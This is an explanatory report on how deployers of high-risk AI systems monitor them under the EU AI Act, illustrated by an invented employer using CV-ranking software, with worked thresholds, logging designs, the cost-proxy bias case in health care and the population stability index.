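# How deployers monitor AI systems against intended behaviour, and what their own traffic cannot show

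## What a deployer of a high-risk AI system has to monitor

Organisations normally test an AI system before they start to use it. Monitoring means continuing to measure the system while it handles real cases, to see whether it still does its job. Most monitoring relies on telemetry, the data that a system records automatically as it runs, such as inputs, outputs, times, software versions and errors. An organisation's telemetry covers its own traffic (the inputs it sends to the system and the outputs it gets back) and usually little else.

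Monitoring AI systems is becoming a legal duty in the European Union. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. For systems in sensitive uses, it requires both the companies that make them and the organisations that use them to monitor how they operate. The Act sets out the monitoring duty on users in a single paragraph, which does not apply yet, and most of the difficulty is in working out what would satisfy it.

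### The parties, the documents and an example

*Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines providers and deployers. A provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A company that builds a system for its own use can be both.

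The Act sets special requirements for high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk for either of two reasons. Its use may be listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, credit scoring and education. Or it may be a product, or a safety component of one, regulated under the laws in Annex I, which cover products such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

The intended purpose is the use for which the provider offers the system, including the context and conditions of that use. The provider specifies it in the technical documentation, in sales material and above all in the instructions for use, which tell the deployer what the system is for and how to use it properly. Article 3 also defines performance as the system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. A monitoring team needs a more specific description of intended behaviour, one that states what the system should do when someone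 uses it for its purpose, precisely enough to check.

The example throughout is an invented employer that receives 20,000 job applications a year and ranks the CVs with a system from a software company. It forwards the 2,000 highest-ranked applications to its recruiters and rejects the other 18,000. The software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The system is high-risk because of its use. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example. The employer's logs contain all 20,000 applications and their rankings, but its recruiters assess only one application in ten themselves.

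### The duties in Article 26

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties in twelve paragraphs, and the monitoring duty is in paragraph 5. Other duties support monitoring. The deployer must use the system in accordance with the instructions and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Several duties have little to do with monitoring, such as an employer's duty to tell workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace, and to tell job applicants that such a system helps to decide about them.

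Its opening words require deployers to monitor the system's operation "on the basis of the instructions for use". The phrase allows a narrow and a broad reading. On the narrow reading, the deployer carries out whatever checks the provider has written down, and a provider who writes little leaves the deployer little to do. On the broad reading, the instructions describe how the system ought to work, and the deployer has to find out by suitable means whether it does work that way. The rest of the paragraph gives the broad reading some support, because it obliges deployers to act on dangers that arise even when they follow the instructions correctly, and a provider's checklist may well not cover those. But a deployer could answer that it need only act on such dangers when they come to its notice, without going out to look for them. The wording alone does not settle the matter. (What the instructions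 must contain is a subject for the next section.)

Monitoring then leads to three kinds of action, depending on what the deployer finds.

1. **Informing the provider.** "Where relevant", the deployer passes information to the provider, which needs it for its own monitoring under Article 72. The paragraph does not define relevance.
2. **Suspending use.** The deployer may have reason to consider that use in accordance with the instructions may result in a risk within the meaning of Article 79(1), which concerns health, safety and fundamental rights. It must then inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the rules, without undue delay. It must also stop using the system.
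3. **Reporting a serious incident.** A deployer that has identified one must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, Article 73, which contains the provider's own reporting rules, applies to the deployer with the necessary adjustments.

The threshold for suspension is fairly low, because the deployer needs only a reason to think the system may present a risk, not proof. But if the employer suspends its ranking system, people have to sort about 385 applications a week by hand, and Article 26 has no rule on how long a suspension lasts or what evidence would end it. The employer that would take on this extra work also judges whether it has a reason to suspend.

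A recruitment system can cause a "serious incident" without physically harming anyone. The definition in Article 3 covers death and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property or the environment. It also covers any incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights. If the system ranked applicants lower because of their ethnic origin, in breach of EU equality law, that would count as a serious incident.

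Both of the stronger duties depend on what the deployer knows. An employer that never examines its 18,000 rejections will seldom have reason to consider that they create a risk, and will seldom identify an incident among them. So how well the deployer monitors largely determines whether the remaining safeguards in paragraph 5 take effect.

### Input data, logs and the rule for banks

Under Article 26(4), a deployer must ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative in view of the system's intended purpose, to the extent that it controls those data. Applicants write their own CVs, so the employer is not responsible for everything in them. But it decides where to advertise, which questions to put on the application form, how its software converts files into text, and which vacancies to use the ranking for. If it used a system meant for office jobs to rank applications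 for warehouse jobs, the mismatch would be within its control.

Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep the logs that the system generates automatically, to the extent that they control them. They must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. A deployer whose system runs on the provider's servers may control few of the logs. If applications arrive at an even pace, six months of the employer's logs would cover 10,000 applications, of which 1,000 were forwarded and 9,000 rejected. That is plenty for spotting a sudden change, but six months is too short for comparing a ranking with how the person performed after a year in the job. An employer that wants to make such comparisons has to justify keeping logs for longer, while data protection law favours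 shorter retention.

If EU financial services law already regulates a financial institution's internal governance, the institution fulfils the monitoring obligation by complying with those governance rules, and it keeps the logs as part of the documentation that financial law requires. As worded, this rule covers only the monitoring obligation, so a bank still has to suspend a risky system and report a serious incident. The rule applies regardless of what the system does, so a bank that ranks job applicants seems to benefit from it as much as a bank that scores loans. However, following governance rules written with financial risk in mind may not reveal a faulty CV ranking.

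### The provider's duty

The provider's monitoring duty under Article 72 is more demanding than the deployer's. According to the European Commission's *Article 72*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, providers must establish and document a post-market monitoring system in proportion to the technology and its risks. They must "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on performance throughout the AI system's lifetime, so that they can evaluate whether it continues to comply with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Where relevant, the analysis must also cover interaction with other AI systems. The monitoring must be based on a written plan, which is part of the technical documentation.

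Unlike Article 72, which covers providers, Article 26 does not require deployers to have a monitoring plan, keep a documented monitoring system or actively collect data. The data that providers collect under Article 72 may come from deployers or from "other sources", which the Act does not list. The phrase still shows that the legislators did not expect deployers' data to be enough for a provider, even one that could combine the traffic of many customers. A single deployer has only its own traffic, and no article obliges it to look further.

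Article 72 also does not entitle the provider to the employer's logs. It refers to data that deployers "may" supply, and Article 26 requires deployers to inform providers only "where relevant". In practice, the contract between the two companies will probably determine how much information they share.

### When the duties apply

None of the duties in Article 26 applies yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", which entered into force on 27 July 2026. Its recitals give late technical standards and the delayed establishment of national authorities as the reasons. Article 26 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk under Annex III, including the CV-ranking system, and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I. Legal 500's *The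 EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed regardless of whether the standards are ready, so companies should not plan on a further extension.

It is less clear when Article 72 starts to apply. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 26. Article 72 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026, when the Act became generally applicable. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a tracker of digital regulation, adopts that reading for products under Section A of Annex I, and also treats the omnibus as having moved their date earlier.

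The rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, and the requirements covered by the provider's monitoring are in Section 2. Neither section applies yet. Read literally, Article 72 would now make providers monitor compliance with requirements that do not bind them, for a class of systems that the law does not yet define. Article 72 therefore seems to apply formally but to have very little practical effect before December 2027.

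The Commission must publish guidance on the provider's monitoring plan, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III date. The original Act let the Commission impose a harmonised template, but the European Union removed that power in the omnibus so that providers could fit the plan to their own organisation.

Deployers of older systems may have no monitoring duties at all. Under Article 111(2), as amended, the Act applies to operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the Chapter III date only if those systems undergo significant changes in design from that date on. According to a recital, the date that counts is that of the first unit of a given type and model. If the software company sold its first copy of the ranking system in 2026 and has not significantly changed the design, the employer could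 acquire its own copy in 2029 and still have no duty under Article 26 to monitor it. To find out whether it has that duty, an employer has to ask the provider when the first copy went on sale and what has changed since. Legal 500 warns companies tempted to launch early that a later redesign would bring the system within the Act. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

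The omnibus also adds Article 4a, which exceptionally allows deployers of high-risk systems to process special categories of personal data, such as ethnic origin or health, to detect and correct bias. The processing must be strictly necessary, and the deployer must be unable to do this effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. The deployer must also delete the special data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. The article may give the employer a legal way to check whether its ranking disadvantages an ethnic minority, but does not require it to check.

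### What the Act leaves to the deployer

Article 26 does not prescribe a dashboard or a metric. It sets no error rate above which the employer must act, no interval between checks and no number of rejected applications that someone must reread. There is a reasonable case for this, since the same article covers exam scoring, credit decisions and lifts, and any single measure would suit few of them. But conscientious deployers cannot tell when they have done enough, and authorities have no obvious standard for faulting careless ones.

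Guidelines could narrow the gap, and the amended Article 96 requires the Commission to issue them for Article 26. Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026) announced in January a programme of guidance for that year, and a fuller list in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* includes a set on the obligations of providers and deployers of high-risk systems. Those guidelines do not seem to have been published. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a Future of Privacy Forum overview from summer 2026, covers the guidelines published by then and lists none on Article 26. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) deal with the earlier question of which systems are high-risk, and according to Legal 500 they were still not final on 20 November.

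American federal agencies have a similar duty under Memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025 by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees them. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026) still cited it for the continuous monitoring requirements on those agencies. The memorandum makes ongoing monitoring one of its minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, and an agency that cannot meet those practices has to stop using the system unless it obtains a waiver. Like Article 26, the memorandum applies directly to the user of the system and sets no common metric. It binds only government bodies, so a private American employer with the same 20,000 applications would have no monitoring duty under it.

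If the law does not specify how to monitor, professional practice might. Rao and colleagues at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), studied how far such practice exists. NIST published their report as NIST AI 800-4. They first drafted a set of monitoring categories from 23 papers, partly by having three language models sort the abstracts. In April and May 2025 they held three workshops, with 33 federal specialists, 26 invited outside experts and 157 members of a NIST consortium. (These figures add up to 216, but the report elsewhere gives a total of over 250.) Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the literature review grew to 87 papers. The team arrived at six kinds of monitoring, which the table applies to the CV-ranking employer.

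| Kind of monitoring | What it measures | An example for the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system continues to work as intended | Does the ranking still place suitable applicants at the top? |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | Does every application receive a ranking, and on time? |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, including quality and transparency | Do recruiters question the ranking or simply follow it? |
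| Security | Where the system is open to attack and misuse | Do applicants hide text in their CVs to rise in the ranking? |
| Compliance | Whether the system adheres to laws, standards and guidelines | Does the employer keep the logs for long enough? |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide downstream effects on people | Do many employers' systems turn away the same people? |

The report's main finding is that the practice is immature. Participants agreed that monitoring after deployment is necessary but said it lacks trusted standards, and one remarked that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Organisational obstacles included cost, a shortage of qualified staff, commercial pressure to move quickly, and poor information sharing between the companies that build systems and those that use them. Privacy was another obstacle, since monitoring a system closely can mean monitoring people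 closely. There was no agreed answer even to basic questions, such as who should monitor, how often, and whether "continuous" monitoring has to be continuous.

This evidence shows what specialists find difficult, but it doesn't measure what deployers do. Many participants were invited, the organisers worked from notes without recordings, and the number of remarks on a subject may have little to do with its importance. The report also focuses mainly on generative AI, although it describes the concepts as relevant to other kinds of machine learning. Still, people who monitor such systems for a living were asking for an established method, and they would be among the first to know if one existed.

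Participants' difficulties with functionality monitoring bear most directly on Article 26. They reported that they lacked high-quality ground truth, meaning correct answers established independently of the system, and that they struggled to detect when performance was getting worse. They were also not sure that anyone had decided what normal performance is and how large a departure from it should trigger a review, which has to be done before anyone can notice a deviation.

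## Turning intended behaviour into something that can be checked

A log of 20,000 applications and their ranks does not record how the system should have ranked them. If the employer finds that the system forwarded 9% of the women who applied in March, it cannot tell from that figure alone whether something is wrong. It needs a reference value, which is a figure or rule to compare the results with. It has to choose this value before the results come in, because afterwards it can nearly always find a standard that its system meets.

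*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, also puts this step first. In this review, a team defines the expected behaviour, baselines and acceptable ranges before collecting evidence. Thresholds depend on the organisation's goals, so engineers need managers and people who know the field to help set them. Participants in the NIST workshops said they lacked such baselines.

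### What the instructions must contain

The instructions for use are the natural place to look for reference values. The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists their minimum content in paragraph 3. Until the article applies, the employer has to ask for the same information in its contract.

| Content required by Article 13(3) | Does it give a reference value? |
|---|---|
| (a) Identity and contact details of the provider | No |
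| (b)(i) Intended purpose | No, but it determines which uses to measure |
| (b)(ii) Accuracy (with its metrics), robustness and cybersecurity, and circumstances that may affect them | Yes for accuracy; the rest may be in words only |
| (b)(iii) Circumstances that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | Seldom; it gives situations to watch for |
| (b)(iv) Features that help to explain the output, where applicable | No |
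| (b)(v) Performance for specific persons or groups, when appropriate | Yes, if the provider includes it |
| (b)(vi) Specifications for input data, or other relevant information on the training, validation and test data, when appropriate | Often, such as permitted languages and file formats |
| (b)(vii) Information for interpreting the output, where applicable | Sometimes, such as what a given score means |
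| (c) Changes to the system and its performance that the provider planned at the first conformity assessment | Sometimes, for performance after the change |
| (d) Human oversight measures | Seldom; the deployer has to turn them into figures |
| (e) Computing resources, expected lifetime and maintenance, with its frequency | Yes, in the form of dates and intervals |
| (f) Means of collecting, storing and interpreting logs, where relevant | No, but measurement depends on them |

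Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers to declare a system's level of accuracy and the metric used to measure it, but prescribes neither. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that "accuracy" in the Act means the system's ability to perform its task, which is broader than the share of correct answers. They argue that choosing a metric means deciding which errors matter most. They expect the European standard now in preparation to cover procedure and leave that decision to providers.

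The decision matters a great deal to the employer. If 1,000 of its 20,000 applicants are suitable, a system with a sensitivity of 80% includes 800 of them in the 2,000 it forwards and rejects the other 200. Its precision is 40%, because the other 1,200 people it forwards are unsuitable. It also correctly rejects 17,800 unsuitable applicants, so 93% of its decisions are right. A system that forwarded nobody would be right 95% of the time, so it would look better than this one if the provider declared only the share of correct decisions.

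Metrics designed for rankings can also omit information that a deployer needs. In a non-binding guide to accuracy, the Spanish AI supervisor AESIA (2025) gives the example of a system that recommends employees for promotion. The provider chooses discounted cumulative gain, which gives credit for each relevant person in the ranking, and less credit the further down that person is. This suits a ranking, but it does not show how many suitable people ended up below the cut-off. An employer that received only this figure would have to ask for the sensitivity separately.

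### Four kinds of requirement

The employer cannot check all its requirements in the same way, because they differ in what counts as a breach.

Some requirements are rules that the system must never break. For instance, every application must receive a rank, and no photograph of an applicant may reach the system. The reference value is zero breaches, so a single one calls for action. Each night, a small program can compare the number of applications received with the number ranked, and search the inputs for image files. "Never discriminate" is hard to check this way, because usually nobody can tell from one application whether the system has broken it.

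Deployers can only check statistical properties, such as accuracy, calibration and error rates by group, over many cases. A promised sensitivity of 80% allows a system to miss one suitable applicant in five, so rejecting one excellent accountant does not breach it. When a system gives probabilities, they should be calibrated, so that about one in five applicants given a 20% chance of being suitable turn out to be suitable. The employer can check this by grouping applicants by score.

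*Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a university course reader by Stoyanovich and Wood, reprints a 2020 article by Kusner and Loftus that describes several measures for comparing groups. One is the "80% rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest rate for any group. If 10,000 men and 10,000 women applied and the system forwarded 1,100 men and 900 women, the rates would be 11% and 9%, and the system would pass with a ratio of 82%. Another measure, equality of opportunity, requires the system to forward the same share of suitable women as of suitable men. The employer can check the 80% rule from its logs if it records applicants' sex, but to check equality of opportunity it also has to know which applicants were suitable. A system that passes the 80% rule may still breach EU equality law.

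Conditions of use concern the system's inputs. The provider's figures hold for certain jobs, languages and file formats, and the employer can count the applications that fall outside them each month. For jobs the figures don't cover, the reference value should be zero, because the employer decides which vacancies to use the ranking for. For CVs from which its software extracts hardly any text, the value might be 1%, with a person reading each one.

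The last kind applies to the people who work with the system. If the instructions call for recruiters to review each forwarded application and override the ranking where necessary, the employer can measure how many applications recruiters open before deciding and how often they depart from the ranking. The override rate is hard to interpret, because a rate near zero may mean that the ranking is excellent or that recruiters accept it without thinking. The employer can learn more by giving the same applications to two groups of recruiters, one with the ranks and one without, and measuring how far their choices differ.

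### From a promised 80% to a rule for action

If the provider promises a sensitivity of 80% for office, accounting and sales jobs, the employer still has a lot to decide before it can check that promise.

The employer has to start with the quantity it wants to check. Sensitivity is the share of suitable applicants whom the system forwards, so someone has to define "suitable". The employer might count an applicant as suitable if two recruiters, reading the application without its rank, would both offer an interview. It should compare this definition with the provider's. It should also ask what cut-off the provider used in its test, because sensitivity rises as a system forwards more people and reaches 100% when it forwards everyone. If the provider reached 80% by forwarding the top fifth of applicants, the employer may not reach 80% by forwarding only the top tenth. And if the employer forwards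 2,000 people when more than 2,500 are suitable, even a perfect ranking cannot reach 80%.

The population is the set of applications for the three named job types, which we assume for simplicity includes all 20,000. The employer should ask whether the promise covers the three types together or each one separately, since good results for accounting applicants don't help sales applicants.

The tolerance has to allow for both the real shortfall the employer will accept and the chance error in the measurement. With 1,000 suitable applicants, each percentage point of sensitivity represents ten people. If the employer will accept at most 50 more misses a year than the provider's figure of 80% implies, its limit is 75%. How many extra misses to accept is a value judgement that cannot be settled statistically. The chance error can be estimated by the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the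 sensitivity and n is the number of suitable applicants in the sample. At a sensitivity of 80%, this is 5.7 points for 50 suitable applicants and 2.8 points for 200. With 50, a system with a true sensitivity of 80% would measure below 75% nearly one time in five. With 200, that would happen about one time in thirty, while a system whose true sensitivity had dropped to 70% would measure below the limit more than nine times in ten.

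The employer wants about 200 suitable applicants per measurement, which largely determines how often it can measure. Only one applicant in twenty is suitable, and the ones the system missed are among the rejections, so recruiters would have to read about 4,000 randomly chosen applications, a fifth of a year's intake. If they did that every quarter, the system would save hardly any work. A workable compromise is to read 1,000 a quarter, treat each quarter's figure as a rough estimate, and apply the 75% limit to the last four quarters combined.

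The employer should write down in advance what happens when a figure crosses the limit, and who is responsible. After one bad quarter, someone might recheck the sample and the input data. If the four-quarter figure falls below 75%, the employer could inform the provider and have recruiters also read the next 1,000 applications in the ranking. If the shortfall lasts another quarter, it could stop using the ranking for that job type. If the missed applicants came mainly from one ethnic group, it should not wait that long, because it might already have to suspend use under Article 26(5). The employer could explain these figures to an authority, though other figures could also be defensible.

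### Testing the provider's figure locally

The provider may have measured its 80% on other employers' applicants. A test score indicates later performance only if the test data represent the cases the system will handle in use, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out. Applicants in another country may write their CVs differently, and other recruiters may have different ideas of who is suitable.

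In intensive care, for example, the published APACHE IVa score estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the score's predictions with what happened in 20,923 stays at 40 hospitals. The score predicted a mortality of 11.0%, and the actual figure was 8.1%. In a low-risk group that made up half of the stays, it predicted 5.4% and the actual figure was 2.4%, but in a moderate-risk group it was about right (5.7% predicted, 5.4% actual). The comparison by group was exploratory because the researchers added it after seeing the data, but it suggests that two hospitals could reach opposite conclusions about the same score just because they admit different patients.

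A deployer can get a local figure by running an acceptance test on its own cases before launch. The employer could take 4,000 of last year's applications for the named job types, when recruiters still sorted them all by hand. Two recruiters read them without seeing last year's decisions or the system's rankings, and agree that 200 applicants are suitable. The system then ranks the 4,000, and the employer looks at the top 400, because it will also forward the top tenth in live use. If 156 of the 200 are among them, the local sensitivity is 78%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 72% to 84%. That is compatible with the provider's promise, and the employer uses 78% as its local reference value.

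The employer should still look at each job type separately. The 156 could be made up of 122 of the 140 suitable office and accounting applicants (87%) and only 34 of the 60 in sales (57%). In that case, the employer would have no good reason to use the ranking for sales jobs.

The limit should stay at 75% because the employer's reasons for it have not changed, although this means more false alarms. If the true figure is 78%, a sample of 200 suitable applicants will fall below the limit about one time in eight.

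If only 144 of the 200 had reached the top 400, the local figure would be 72%, with an interval of about 66% to 78%, and the employer would have evidence that the promise does not hold for its applicants. It could demand an explanation, forward more applications or decide not to launch. Launching anyway with 72% as the new baseline would be a mistake, because monitoring could then detect whether the system had become worse, but not that it had fallen short from the start.

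### When a system meets the standard and misses the intention

All this assumes that the employer is measuring what it cares about. That assumption failed in a well-known case from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that helped choose patients for care-management programmes, which give extra attention to people with complex illnesses. The algorithm was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted medical costs as a proxy for need.

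The researchers had data from a large academic hospital on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, including risk scores, costs and medical records. The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment if their score was above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors. The researchers compared the costs and health of Black and White patients with the same score.

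The algorithm predicted costs well. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Even a dashboard that tracked cost accuracy separately by race would have shown two almost identical lines. The gap of 3 to 4% would not have revealed the problem, since Black patients cost slightly more than White patients with the same score.

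Black patients at the 97th percentile were sicker, however, with an average of 4.8 chronic conditions compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of conditions, probably because of barriers to care, distrust and discrimination. An algorithm that predicted costs correctly therefore underestimated how sick Black patients were. When the researchers simulated a selection without this gap in health, Black patients made up 46.5% of those above the 97th percentile, up from 17.7%.

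Doctors' review corrected little of this. Of the patients who actually enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each score level. Picking the patients with the most predicted illness within each level would have raised the share to 26.9%. Changing what the algorithm predicted made much more difference. The manufacturer confirmed the findings on 3.7 million patients, and a trial version that predicted a mixture of health and cost reduced the excess illness among Black patients with the same score as white patients by 84%.

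Cost was an understandable choice because the data were easy to obtain, the programmes existed partly to save money, and a Society of Actuaries comparison of ten widely used algorithms also judged them by how well they predicted cost. A hospital that checked the industry's standard would have found the same wrong reference value. In their later *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), Obermeyer and his co-authors write that algorithms built to predict the wrong thing are "far more common" than those that are built to predict the right thing but do it badly for underserved groups. They base this on their own work, not on a survey.

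A better target may not be enough either. Modenesi and colleagues used synthetic data from the same study and converted the cost score into a prediction of chronic conditions. The average prediction was 1.35 conditions, close to the 1.36 observed. But it was 0.78 too low for a group containing a third of the records, mostly patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, and too high for everyone else. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) discusses a further problem, "omitted payoffs bias", which arises when people care about things the available data do not capture.

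The same objection applies to the employer's own standard. "Two recruiters would offer an interview" measures agreement with recruiters. If the recruiters undervalue people who have taken career breaks, a system could reach 80% by doing the same. As one precaution, the employer can write down the aim behind each measure and periodically check the measure against that aim using a different kind of evidence, such as a work test given to some applicants regardless of their rank.

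### Whose intention counts

In law, the provider defines an AI system's intended purpose. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* traces the concept to EU product safety law. Deployers have good reasons to monitor against this purpose. The provider tested the system for it, so the test results may mean little for any other use. The wording is also the same for every customer, which makes reports from different deployers comparable, and neither side can rewrite it after a failure. If each deployer monitored against its own hopes, the provider would receive complaints about things it never promised.

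The provider has an interest in choosing a purpose that is easy to fulfil. A system could rank CVs perfectly "by similarity to the job description" and still reject the best applicants, even though the employer bought it to find good staff. Applicants, who will probably never see the instructions, want a fair reading. Kusner and Loftus argue that the people an algorithm is likely to affect are best placed to advise on difficult ethical questions and historical context, and propose a rotating panel that would include these people. An applicant with a disability may well know of a kind of misjudgement that neither company has thought of. But applicants also compete with one another for the same interviews, so they are probably more help in deciding what to measure than in setting the limit.

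In the care-management case, the algorithm's stated goal was to predict complex health needs, according to Obermeyer and colleagues. A hospital that took those words literally would have counted illnesses and found the gap. The mistake was to treat the metric as the purpose. The case therefore supports keeping to the provider's purpose, provided the deployer reads it in its ordinary sense and does not simply adopt the provider's metric.

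Checking a system against its provider's intended purpose is not enough, because a system can endanger fundamental rights while doing exactly what its provider intended. An employer using a hiring system would do best to measure sensitivity to check the provider's promise, later job performance to check its own aim, and selection and error rates by group to check that applicants are treated fairly. It should also report these measures separately. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that a combined score makes it hard to see how much weight each concern received. If sensitivity stays at 80% while new staff keep leaving within a year, someone with authority over hiring has to decide which matters more.

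## From logs to alerts: how monitoring compares observed with expected behaviour

Once the employer has written down its reference values, it needs observed values to compare them with, and most of these come from logs. Each log entry describes one event, but a reference value describes hundreds or thousands of applications. Software therefore has to join the entries, count them, compare the totals with the reference and alert someone if the difference is too large. A mistake at any of these steps can cause a false alert or hide a real fault.

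### One application's path through the logs

Suppose an accountant is one of 240 applicants for a job, and the employer forwards the top 24. She ranks 18th, and three days later a recruiter reads her CV and invites her to an interview. By then her application has left records in the employer's application software, on the provider's servers and in the recruiters' own tool.

| Stage | What the logs should record | Versions to record with it |
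|---|---|---|
| Input | Application number, time received, vacancy, file format, language, number of characters extracted from the CV | Application form, file-conversion software, job advertisement |
| Model | Start and end of the ranking, any error | Ranking model and its settings |
| Output | Score, rank (18 of 240), forwarded or rejected | Cut-off rule (top tenth) |
| Human decision | Recruiter, time of opening the CV, whether the rank was visible, decision, reason for any override | Guidance to recruiters |

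The version identifiers help the employer find the cause of a change. If scores drop in the second week of March and the employer installed new file-conversion software on 9 March, it can check that software first. The provider needs further identifiers to trace a fault back to the training data. *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the Act's logging rules, recommends one for each dataset and one for each run that produces a model.

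Logging the full CV would make later investigation easiest, but it would also create a second store of personal data. The employer could instead log only measurements, such as the length and language of the text. These are enough for most charts, but not to explain why the system ranked one accountant 18th and another 180th.

Many systems record the human decision in the least detail. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs, versions and errors are not enough for work that people and AI systems share, because many serious failures come from unclear roles and poor oversight. If the employer's log records only that a candidate was "invited", nobody can tell from it whether the recruiter read the CV or simply accepted the system's ranking.

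Software then joins the records by application number. This is easy if all three systems use the same number. If the provider's servers assign their own, someone has to store which numbers belong together. The employer should count the records that fail to match, because they will be missing from every later chart and may well be unusual cases, such as applications that candidates withdrew and resubmitted. Recruiters' decisions also arrive days or weeks after the ranks. If the employer calculates last week's share of suitable applicants on Monday morning, the figure will depend on which applications the recruiters read first, so it's better to wait a few weeks.

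The accountant's application is now one of about 385 in that week's totals. For each week and job type, the software calculates figures such as the error rate and the average score, and plots them on charts. When a point falls outside its limit, the software alerts whoever is responsible. The alert should give the observed value, the reference value, the number of applications used to calculate the observed value, and any version that changed during the period.

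### What Article 12 requires

The AI Act leaves most of this design open. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must technically allow the automatic recording of events over its lifetime. It must be able to record events relevant for three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or which may result in a substantial modification of it
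- the provider's monitoring under Article 72
- the deployer's monitoring under Article 26(5)

The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the inputs that led to a match and the people who verified the results. The article has no such list for CV-ranking systems, so a provider might log scores without model versions and maintain that it complies. An employer could reply that such logs hardly enable it to monitor the system.

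Two draft standards would add detail. The draft international standard on AI system logging from the standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) lists the typical parts of a log entry: the time, the source, a code for the type of event, the data themselves and a severity level. Under this draft, risk is the main criterion for choosing which events to log, and the technical documentation must justify the choice. Developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running, according to its introduction. The companion European draft, prEN 18229-1, also covers events for deployers' monitoring, according to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by VDE, the German electrical engineering association.

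The European standard would carry more legal weight, because a provider that followed it could be presumed to comply with the Act. But *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that neither standard was final in June. An employer that signs a contract now should therefore list the log fields it wants.

### Service health

The simplest comparison is between the service the employer expects and the service it gets. It covers how many applications received no rank, how many requests ended in an error, and how long the other requests took. The expected values can come from the contract, and the logs contain all the necessary data.

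Averages can mislead here too. If the system ranks 95% of applications in two seconds and the other 5% in ten minutes, the mean delay is about 32 seconds, which is not close to the delay for any application. Charting both the median (two seconds) and the 99th percentile (ten minutes) is more useful.

A service can run normally and still produce poor rankings. If the conversion software returns empty text, the system may give it a low score in two seconds without an error message. The employer has to check the contents of the inputs and outputs to catch this.

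### Distributions and the population stability index

Banks have long compared distributions to monitor credit scores, because it can take a year to find out which borrowers default. Their usual measure is the population stability index (PSI), and Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, still describe it as the most widely used one. The formula is

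PSI = Σ(aᵢ − eᵢ) ln(aᵢ/eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the share of cases in band i at the time of reference, aᵢ is the share now, and ln is the natural logarithm. If nothing has changed, the index is zero. Every change adds to it, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign.

Suppose the employer divides last year's scores into four bands with a quarter of the applications in each. This month, 40% of applications fall into the lowest band and 10% into the highest.

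| Score band | Reference (e) | Now (a) | a − e | ln(a/e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% | 40% | 0.15 | 0.470 | 0.071 |
| Second | 25% | 30% | 0.05 | 0.182 | 0.009 |
| Third | 25% | 20% | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.011 |
| Highest | 25% | 10% | −0.15 | −0.916 | 0.137 |
| PSI | | | | | 0.228 |

The employer would not notice this shift by counting decisions, because it always forwards the top tenth, however far the scores fall.

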